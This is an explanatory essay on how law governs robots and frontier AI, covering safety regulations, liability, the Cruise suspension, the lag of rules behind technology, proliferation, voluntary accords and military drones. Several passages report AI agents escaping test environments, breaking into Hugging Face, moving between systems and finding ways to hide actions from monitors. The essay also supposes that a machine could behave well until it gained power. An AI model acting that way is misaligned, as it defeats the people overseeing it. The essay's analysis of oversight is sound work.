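Britain has gone further with one kind of robot, the driverless vehicle. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and if nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself.

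The authorities can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information, or giving false information about safety, is a crime. The government plans to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027. Unlike Asimov's laws, the Act settles in advance which company is responsible for the machine's decisions.

### Laws on the models that could run robots

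Product laws apply to a robot, but the AI that plans its actions might control thousands of other robots or no others. Newer laws apply to frontier AI, the most capable general models, whether people use them in robots or elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their makers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order its withdrawal and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment also sets out how the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines over AI systems it supervises directly.

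California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law is one of the few to address loss of control explicitly. It counts a model's escape from the control of its developer or user as a possible source of catastrophe.

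New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315.

Many robot models are probably too small for these laws. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each of the model's adjustable settings and each fragment of training text. A model with five billion settings and four trillion fragments would need

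6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ calculations,

about 80 times below the European threshold and 800 times below California's. A small model that folds shirts is also an unlikely source of catastrophe. The frontier laws would be more likely to apply to a large planning model that told many such robots what to do.

| Law or standard | Who is bound | Main duty | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
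| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers, importers and distributors | Assess risks, meet safety requirements, keep the machine correctable | Ban or recall; national penalties | 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery under the EU amendment | The Commission first, then makers | Add AI Act protections to the Machinery Regulation | As for the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers; importers in some cases | Compensate people for harm from defective products | Damages without an upper limit | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
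| ISO 10218:2025 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Build and install industrial robots safely | None of its own | 2025 |
| ISO standard on humanoid stability | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Reduce the danger from falls | None of its own | Expected by mid-2028 |
| China's humanoid standards | Mostly voluntary for makers | Follow common rules for parts, whole robots and safety | Depends on the law or contract that refers to them | Framework published in 2026 |
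| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The company responsible for the vehicle; licensed operators | Drive as safely as a careful and competent person | Fines, loss of authorisation, prosecution for false safety information | Planned for late 2027 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Makers of such models | Document them; for the riskiest, test them, reduce risks and report incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
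| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

### Why the law might be enough

The optimistic case starts from the authorities' power to keep unsafe products off the market. A company can't make money from a humanoid robot in Europe until it can show that the robot is safe enough to sell. Liability gives companies a reason to care about safety after the sale too, and insurers strengthen it by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them.

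Robots also spread more slowly and visibly than software. Morgan Stanley expects a billion humanoids by 2050, according to Mint. To reach that total from about 20,000 in 2025, their number would have to double roughly every 19 months. Even at that pace, regulators would see many generations of robots at work before the total reached a billion, and they could change the rules after each one. But a company can change the software in existing robots overnight, so this argument applies better to the number of robots than to their behaviour.

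Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest statement of the optimistic view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and remained under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Adoption is usually the slowest step, they argue, because organisations have to rearrange their work and, in dangerous fields, need evidence that a system is reliable.

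Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a large American hospital software company that sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Failures like this make hospitals careful about the next product, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution in other fields where mistakes can kill.

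Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people could keep control of a superintelligent machine without fully aligning it with human values. Engineers already monitor systems, limit what they can access, add automatic cut-offs and require approval for risky actions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision. Companies would have a commercial reason to pay for it, because an AI system that often ignored instructions would be a poor product. Where that incentive was too weak, regulation could strengthen it.

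They therefore argue, in answer to Bostrom, that an AI that misunderstood its goal badly enough to threaten humanity would first have to be given power over something important. Before that, it would have had to work reliably in many less important jobs, where such misunderstandings would show. In their view, people can withhold power from a machine however intelligent it is. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

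The argument is convincing for machines that people buy and install. A factory owner will not put a robot that keeps dropping boxes in charge of the building. The argument is weaker for systems that cause harm before anyone adopts them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. The essay also assumes that bad goals would show up in minor jobs, but they would not if a capable machine had a reason to behave well until it had more power.

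### What happened when robots hurt people

Robots have killed workers since 1979, when a machine that fetched parts struck Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. In 1981, Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki factory in Japan after he climbed over a safety fence to work on a robot instead of opening the gate, which would have cut the power.

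Employers responded to this danger mainly by keeping people and robots apart. The European Union requires dangerous moving parts to have fixed guards, gates that stop the machine when someone opens them, or other protective devices, and the guards must not be easy to bypass. The United States has no federal regulation specific to robots, but it requires employers to guard machines and to cut their power during maintenance.

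Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. That is about 1.6 a year, out of roughly 5,000 annual deaths from injuries at work. In most cases, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker, often during maintenance, when someone may have to go inside the fence that normally protects workers.

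The low number of deaths doesn't prove that the law prevented more. Accidents stop production, so employers have their own reason to avoid them, and most workers never go near a robot. But investigators could identify what went wrong in the deaths that did occur, and fences, gates and power cut-offs could prevent a repeat.

### How Cruise lost its permits

A clearer test of the law came in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

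On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The department said the vehicles were not safe for the public and accused Cruise of leaving the dragging out of its account of the accident. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video and that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

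Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country within days and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

California's utilities commission, the federal road safety agency and the Justice Department together fined Cruise about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its permission to operate and the public's trust did Cruise far more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see the driverless car industry as an example of careful companies outlasting careless ones, and Waymo did keep expanding after Cruise had gone. But the suspension depended on officials finding out about the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it first learned of it from another agency.

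### Humanoids behind barriers

Companies have so far been as cautious with humanoids as with industrial arms. Mint reports that Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. Other companies have replaced the legs with wheels and a heavy base so that the robot won't fall over. Still others are adding safety chips, or cameras around the workplace that warn the robot when a person is near. Customers want robots to work alongside people, but the cage is a sign that makers can't yet show this is safe.

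Humanoid makers told the *Wall Street Journal* that they knew of no one whom a humanoid had seriously injured or killed, although one robot had danced out of control in a restaurant and another had kicked a small child during a show in China. This is encouraging but says little about a future with many more robots. Suppose that humanoids had worked for a total of 20,000 robot-years without a serious injury. A standard statistical rule puts the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that record at

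3/20,000 = 0.00015 injuries per robot a year.

With a billion humanoids, that rate would mean 150,000 serious injuries a year. The true rate could be far lower, or it could be higher in homes, because many of today's robots work in laboratories or behind barriers.

### From accidents to loss of control

The accidents in all three cases were limited in scale. Someone was hurt, or plainly could have been, and the machine stopped or stayed behind its fence. People then found the cause and changed the rules or the design. This works because each accident leaves nearly everyone alive and in charge, and because the next machine is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

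Some of these requirements would probably help against loss of control. A robot that often ignored its stop button would fail a safety test whether the cause was a loose wire or an unintended goal. Early failures would probably be small, because the first machines would be weaker and bad at hiding their aims. Recalls, tamper records and incident reports could help officials notice a pattern across many robots. A takeover that needed large numbers of robots would therefore have to get past many inspections, any of which might expose it.

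But people could not apply the lessons of a failure that caused a permanent loss of control. Fences became standard after robots had killed people, and California acted against Cruise after a woman had been injured. A law that depends on learning from failures can prevent a takeover only if smaller failures come first and people recognise what they mean. Product tests also assess machines one model at a time, whereas the danger might come from many different systems acting together. And if robots replaced people gradually, every robot could pass its safety assessment.

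Liability weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a company worth $50 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion,

but the most the company can expect to lose is

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

If a company couldn't afford to compensate everyone harmed by a disaster, skipping a safety measure to save $100 million would look profitable to its owners. In the earlier example of the $2,000 sensor, the company could afford to compensate everyone, so its interests matched the public's. For extreme risks, the law has to stop the company from taking the gamble in the first place, through tests, permits or limits on what it may build.

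No authority has ever kept an advanced robot off the market because its makers couldn't show that people would always be able to correct it, so the record is less reassuring about loss of control than it could be. From January 2027, European authorities will have clear legal grounds to block such a robot, even if it has never hurt anyone.

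## How might those laws fail?

Laws that let officials block a dangerous robot help only if officials recognise the danger in time and are willing to act, and if nobody can build the same robot in a more permissive country. The events of 2026 give some evidence both for and against these conditions being met.

### Rules that arrive late

Technology often changes faster than law, a gap that legal scholars call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and his co-editors used the term in the title of a 2011 book. Roboticists have long made the same complaint. *How fearful should we be about the rise of the robots?* (Nimmo, 2015) reported that the academic founders of the new Foundation for Responsible Robotics argued that lawmakers were struggling to keep up. The delay in lawmaking has done little visible harm since then, partly because capable household robots have also been delayed.

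David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A government could easily restrict humanoid robots today, but it would have to guess which restrictions matter. Once robots harvested the crops and staffed the hospitals, it would have a much better idea of which ones matter, but they would be much harder to impose.

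Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can reverse later. Europe's requirement that people can always correct a machine applies this advice to individual robots, but it doesn't prevent a society from becoming dependent on robots as a whole. Even if every robot in a country had a working stop button, stopping them all might leave people hungry.

Liu applies both ideas to embodied AI. He uses the term governance lag for the delay between a measurable change in how people use robots and an official response that can deal with the effects. It has three parts:

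- Observational lag is the time governments take to notice. Official statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 workers, but they don't show which tasks the robots have taken over.
- Institutional lag is the time from noticing to acting. A labour ministry that watches for job losses may miss a warehouse where everyone stays employed but robots do more of the work each month.
- Distributive lag is the time until help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the people who lost out.

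Liu wants large companies to report regularly on their use of robots, with certain changes triggering an official review. His illustrative trigger for a warehouse operator is a rise of more than 20% in robots' operating hours within a year, together with a fall of more than 10% in human working hours on the same tasks. If robot hours rose from 50,000 to 62,000 (24%) and human hours fell from 200,000 to 176,000 (12%), the review would start even if nobody had lost a job. Liu is writing about jobs and economic power rather than a takeover, so his proposal would help mainly against gradual replacement.

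How much a delay matters depends on how fast robots multiply. If their number doubles every *T* years, a law that comes *L* years late has to deal with

2^(L/T)

times as many robots. The number of robots worldwide last took six years to double, and at that pace a three-year delay means 1.4 times as many. If the number doubled every year, as in Binder's automated economy, the same delay would mean eight times as many.

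Laws can come late, as the European Union's 2026 amendment clearly shows. Besides changing where the rules for machinery are set out, it delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It moved the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products. Robots face the same one-year delay, because the Commission's equivalent requirements for machinery don't have to apply until August 2028 either.

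Supporters wanted the postponement because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law. The European Commission said the new timetable would help ensure that standards and other support were ready before the duties began. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, also presented the change as a step towards greater competitiveness, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

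The practical reason is sound, since a company can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. But the same reason would justify another postponement if the standards were late again, and AI developers don't stop work in the meantime. The amendment also has a grace period for high-risk systems already on sale. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the new date can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The grace period covers products still under that part of the AI Act, such as toys and lifts, and gives their makers a reason to launch early.

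China is also writing rules while its factories expand. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed nine compulsory national standards for humanoid robots. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the ministry has so far asked the public only whether to begin work on them, and that each draft may take 18 months. Three robot makers, UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot, are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. They know the machines well, but they stand to gain from lenient rules.

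Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official expected over 100,000 for the whole year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The full-year figure is at least five times most estimates of worldwide shipments in 2025. Even if production stopped growing, China would build about 150,000 more humanoids in the 18 months allowed for drafting. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people adopt new technology slowly now looks weaker for humanoids than it did a year ago, although factories can make robots faster than customers find work for them.

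A delayed law can still come in time, however. No country would depend on a few hundred thousand humanoids, and most of them could do little harm. Governments can also act quickly when alarmed. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. Each year of delay would become much more dangerous if robots started to multiply without human labour.

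### What the rules leave out

A law passed in time may still not cover the problem. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues reviewed policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They listed 12 risks from embodied AI and judged how well existing rules cover each one for conventional robots, driverless vehicles and software agents. Physical harm and threats to privacy had the best coverage. The review found that rules for all three technologies were seriously lacking on five risks: job losses, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment to machines, and sweeping changes to society. Most of these are central to gradual replacement, so the law is weakest against the version of the prediction in which machines don't need to rebel.

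Perlo and colleagues also found problems with the rules on physical safety. Driverless cars are fairly easy to certify because they stay on roads, but a general-purpose robot might enter homes, shops and schools. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to show that such a robot is safe, yet the researchers found no adequate process for judging this. They consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that now test materials and locks to do it, and they leave open whether governments should create a specialised regulator instead.

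A laboratory would also have few reliable tests to use. Perlo and colleagues want tests of whether a robot trained in simulation behaves the same way in the real world, stays within its stated area of operation, and resists manipulation. Researchers have already hijacked commercial robots, so testing only for accidents would not be enough.

The rules for monitoring robots after they are sold are also unclear. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A company can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory. They raise a more serious question about the duty to keep machines correctable, which could mean that a person must be able to redirect the robot while it moves, or only that the maker can send it a software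 update. The rules also don't settle whether users, governments or private companies should monitor the robots.

The difference matters most for large fleets. A worker can correct one warehouse robot by hand, but a manufacturer would correct 100,000 of them by changing their software remotely. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the same remote access. Liu adds that the company that trains the AI model may have no presence where robots use it, so an inspector at the warehouse may never see who really controls the robots.

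Perlo and colleagues also ask, but don't answer, whether governments should let embodied AI systems build other embodied AI systems. The question is important because machines that depend on human workers can't outlast those workers. The Machinery Regulation doesn't limit how many robots a company may build for its own factories, and it doesn't require people on the production line.

A complete ban would be hard to write, because ordinary factories have used robot arms to make robot arms for decades. A narrower law could require human approval for each new automated factory, or keep some essential supply, such as chips, under separate human control. Either would slow production somewhat, and factory owners would object. But such a law would be much easier to introduce before fully automated factories exist than afterwards, when their owners would have a lot of money to lose.

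The review leaves out military robots and China. The Chinese proposals would fill one of the five large gaps, at least in theory. Robots would always have to show that they are robots, and their makers could not design them to encourage emotional dependence. Each robot would also need an identifier that nobody can alter, which could help investigators trace a dangerous one.

The rules for drones are a reason to think lawmakers can close other gaps. According to Perlo and colleagues, the European Union requires a remote pilot to be responsible for every drone flight, even when the drone navigates by itself. Britain requires drones to be able to land safely after a system failure or a lost connection, and the United States requires them to broadcast their identity and location. Lawmakers could adapt all three rules for walking robots, although a robot inside a private house would be harder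 to monitor than a drone in the open air.

### Would production move elsewhere?

Even a well-designed law applies only where a government can enforce it. Binder thinks regulation will slow automation but can't stop it once AGI arrives. If one American state banned automated factories, companies would build them in a neighboring state, which would get the profits. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep the technology out of every other country, and both would always be tempted to break the agreement.

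On Binder's assumptions, a single small exception could be enough. Suppose that a country with 1% of the world's industrial output doubled it every year while the other 99% stood still. It would match the rest of the world after

log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 years.

This would take about 11 years at the 20-month doubling time Binder gives for an economy that reinvests half its output. Neither figure includes the time needed to build the first automated factories. A small country would also struggle to obtain all the materials and machines.

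Countries have limited dangerous technology before. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A treaty, inspections and American promises to defend allies all helped, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. But North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Non-proliferation is still worthwhile with a few exceptions, because bombs can't copy themselves as robots might. An automated factory would also be harder to give up than a bomb, because it would earn money.

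Human cloning is a case of almost complete restraint. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person has been born, even though some countries have no national ban. The demand is small, most attempts in animals fail, and many people find the idea repugnant. None of this is true of factory robots. Restraint has failed at least once in a related field. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

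The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better test of Binder's argument because it restricted something profitable. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so staying out brought little advantage. But companies could switch to substitutes at a modest cost. If Binder is right about growth, a country that gave up automated factories would sacrifice far more and have no substitute.

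Control of the chip supply could make an agreement on robots easier to enforce. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A few governments could therefore deny these chips to a country that broke the rules, much as suppliers of nuclear equipment can withhold it.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but some still get through. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report allegations in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China. Members of both American parties have responded by calling for stricter controls. Restrictions also give the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own chips, and robots might be able to run on older ones. Chip controls are therefore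 more likely to delay a determined country than to stop it permanently.

Governments also already restrict trade in robots. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reports that the United States banned foreign-made humanoids in July 2026. From 29 December, Chinese exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots, robot joints and software. Neither measure limits how many robots the two countries build for themselves. The measures show that governments can control robots at the border, and perhaps that both countries see robots as an advantage they would be reluctant to give up.

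Binder makes a strong case that the whole world is unlikely to abstain forever from something so profitable, but his case against a temporary or partial limit is weaker. Countries with large markets can refuse to import robots that break their safety rules, and the few countries that control advanced chips could agree on conditions for supplying them. A 15-year agreement might give engineers time to find out how to keep very capable machines under control. The countries involved would have to want it, and the two largest are now mostly competing.

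### Promises and enforcement

The United States relies mainly on companies' promises to restrain its most capable AI systems. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of checks. The companies will monitor their models, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for seeing that problems get fixed.

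President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry. Robot makers that did not sign have made no commitments under it. The accord mainly covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems unexpectedly.

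The accord has since become somewhat more concrete. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since they only "will aim to" meet by the January date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, which would answer the main objection to it.

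A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Binder's argument also applies to companies, since a firm that stops alone may only hand its customers to a less careful rival. But if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others.

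Companies nevertheless paused training later that year, although no law required it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them reached the internet through a configuration error. It also shelved a model planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

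The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the September pause to have AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the problems before it resumed training on 1 October, and that no easy route to the internet would have let agents hide from its monitors.

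Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs are sufficient. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had corrected every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

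These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. But they were short, and OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when to continue. For a company three months ahead of its rivals, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of the lead. A six-month pause would last twice as long as the lead, and no company has yet shown that it would voluntarily accept such a loss.

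The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into several AI companies and is likely to demand documents and testimony from executives. Senator Josh Hawley began a separate inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A new federal task force is also studying whether existing liability law could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Liu counts formal investigations, but not public statements, as real responses to a problem, so by his standard these inquiries achieve more than the accord does on its own. The inquiries mostly concern past conduct, however, and the FTC can't require a developer to prove that its next model is safe.

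Congress might give the federal government the power to stop the release of unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would do this, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Other proposals range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds support for some measures in both parties, but says their scope and timing are uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while Trump remains president.

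The White House has also blocked a state bill. The bill, in Utah, would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's Republican majority leader. The bill then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

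Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it. He also opposes a federal proposal to freeze state AI laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, answered that companies need consistent rules nationwide and that conflicting ones are especially costly for small businesses. A strong national law would be simpler and could protect everyone, but a weak one that overrode state laws would prevent states from correcting its mistakes.

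Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. More recently, the sponsors of a House bill on frontier AI began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Voters may put more pressure on politicians than the companies' promises do. In an exit poll at the November 2026 congressional elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Jedlička finds this kind of organised opposition missing from accounts of gradual disempowerment. Many of these voters may care more about electricity bills than about losing control of machines. But communities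 can still delay data centres without waiting for Congress, because these are large, fixed buildings that need power and permits.

### Which failures could be permanent?

Most failures of law would cause more accidents, not a loss of control. If the standard for walking robots came two years late, more people might be hurt by falling robots, but makers could still recall the robots. Failures that prevent people from making such corrections are far more dangerous.

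| Failure | Likely result at first | How it could become irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards come late | More injuries | Unlikely to, as long as people can still recall or stop the robots |
| Nobody independently checks how developers monitor their models | More break-ins by AI agents | A more capable system hides its actions until people can no longer stop it |
| One poorly protected update system controls a large fleet | Many robots fail together | An attacker or AI system also disables the stop controls |
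| A permissive country lets machines run and expand its industry | Other countries fall behind | People there lose control of the machines, and nobody else is strong enough to intervene |
| Governments do not respond to gradual replacement | Wages and bargaining power fall | People lose the influence they would need to change the law |

None of these failures is enough on its own for robots to overrun humanity. In the second and third rows, an AI system would also need a reason to resist people and the ability to succeed, unless a person deliberately misused the machines. In the last row, people would have many years to object before they lost their influence.

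Accident figures are a poor guide to the risk of many robots failing at once. Suppose that each of 100,000 robots has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a dangerous failure. If the failures are independent, there will be about ten a year, and officials can investigate every one. Now suppose that the robots share one update system, with a one-in-10,000 chance a year that it makes all of them dangerous at once. The average is still ten failures a year, but in almost every year there will be none. A regulator that counted only injuries would conclude that the second fleet was safer.

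## Do military robots escape the rules?

Europe's rule that people must always be able to correct and stop a machine doesn't apply to robots built to fight. Armies also have stronger reasons than warehouse owners to want machines that keep working when nobody is in contact with them.

### What civilian law leaves out

Like the Machinery Regulation, the EU's AI Act has a military exemption. It covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a company that sells the same vision system to hospitals and armies still has to comply.

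The preamble to the AI Act justifies this exemption by calling public international law the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. But international agreements on AI also tend to leave out the military. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. In November 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution expressly excludes military use.

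Secrecy makes outside checks difficult too. The Pentagon revised its principles for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public found out only because Bloomberg News saw the document, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Inspectors can count missiles and measure enriched uranium, but even with full access they would have trouble verifying that a drone needs a person's approval to attack. That may depend on one software setting, which the drone's owner could change after the inspectors leave.

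### Why armies want machines that work alone

Most small attack drones send live video to a pilot by radio and receive steering commands in return. An enemy can drown out the signal with a stronger one, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. A drone that can finish its attack without the signal is much harder to stop.

An army can still keep a person in control of a drone when radio signals are jammed. Since 2024, both sides in Ukraine have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The fibre carries the video and commands, and radio jamming can't affect it. It can snag, though, and it limits the drone's range.

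Speed is a harder problem. Suppose 20 drones flying at 50 metres a second come into view two kilometres away, giving the defenders 40 seconds to respond. If a person needs five seconds to check and approve each shot, they can approve only eight. An army could give that person more time with better sensors, or let them approve the defence once and leave the individual shots to software.

An army short of soldiers has another reason to automate, because a remote-controlled drone normally needs at least one trained operator for its whole flight.

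### What is in use

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that doesn't name the source of the estimate. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, gave the same figure in 2025 for casualties on both sides. He speaks for a country at war, and no independent body has been able to check the number. The figure includes all kinds of drones, and people steer most of them.

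| Type of control | Who chooses the target | What happens if the link fails | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot, who also steers | The drone usually misses or crashes | Very common in Ukraine |
| Automated final approach | A person, before the last part of the flight | The drone continues to the chosen target | Established in Ukraine, but without a reliable count |
| Independent choice of targets | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | The weapon can search and attack anyway | Long-standing in some air defences; a few reported cases among newer drones |

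Ground robots in Ukraine are mostly remote-controlled. They carry ammunition, evacuate wounded soldiers and lay mines, and a few carry machine guns. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply 15,000 of them in 2025. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. Another unit later claimed that an armed robot had held a position for 45 days. Both claims come from a warring party. People operated the machines from a distance in both cases, so the cases are evidence that robots can take soldiers' places in dangerous spots, but not that they can replace soldiers' judgement.

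In an automated final approach, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, typically a few hundred metres or more. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Much of her information came from Ukrainian officials and companies, who have an interest in good results. The manufacturer Auterion said that year it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by December.

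Weapons that choose their own targets are older than the war in Ukraine. Since about 1980, warships have carried the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Israel's Harpy drone, in use since the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and dives into them. Fast missiles and military radars are fairly easy to tell apart from civilian objects, but it is much harder to tell a soldier from a farmer, especially if the soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

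The evidence that newer drones choose targets in combat is thin. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator, but they didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks on their own, but this is the manufacturer's own claim. Activists quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armies have used such drones in some cases but have not introduced them widely.

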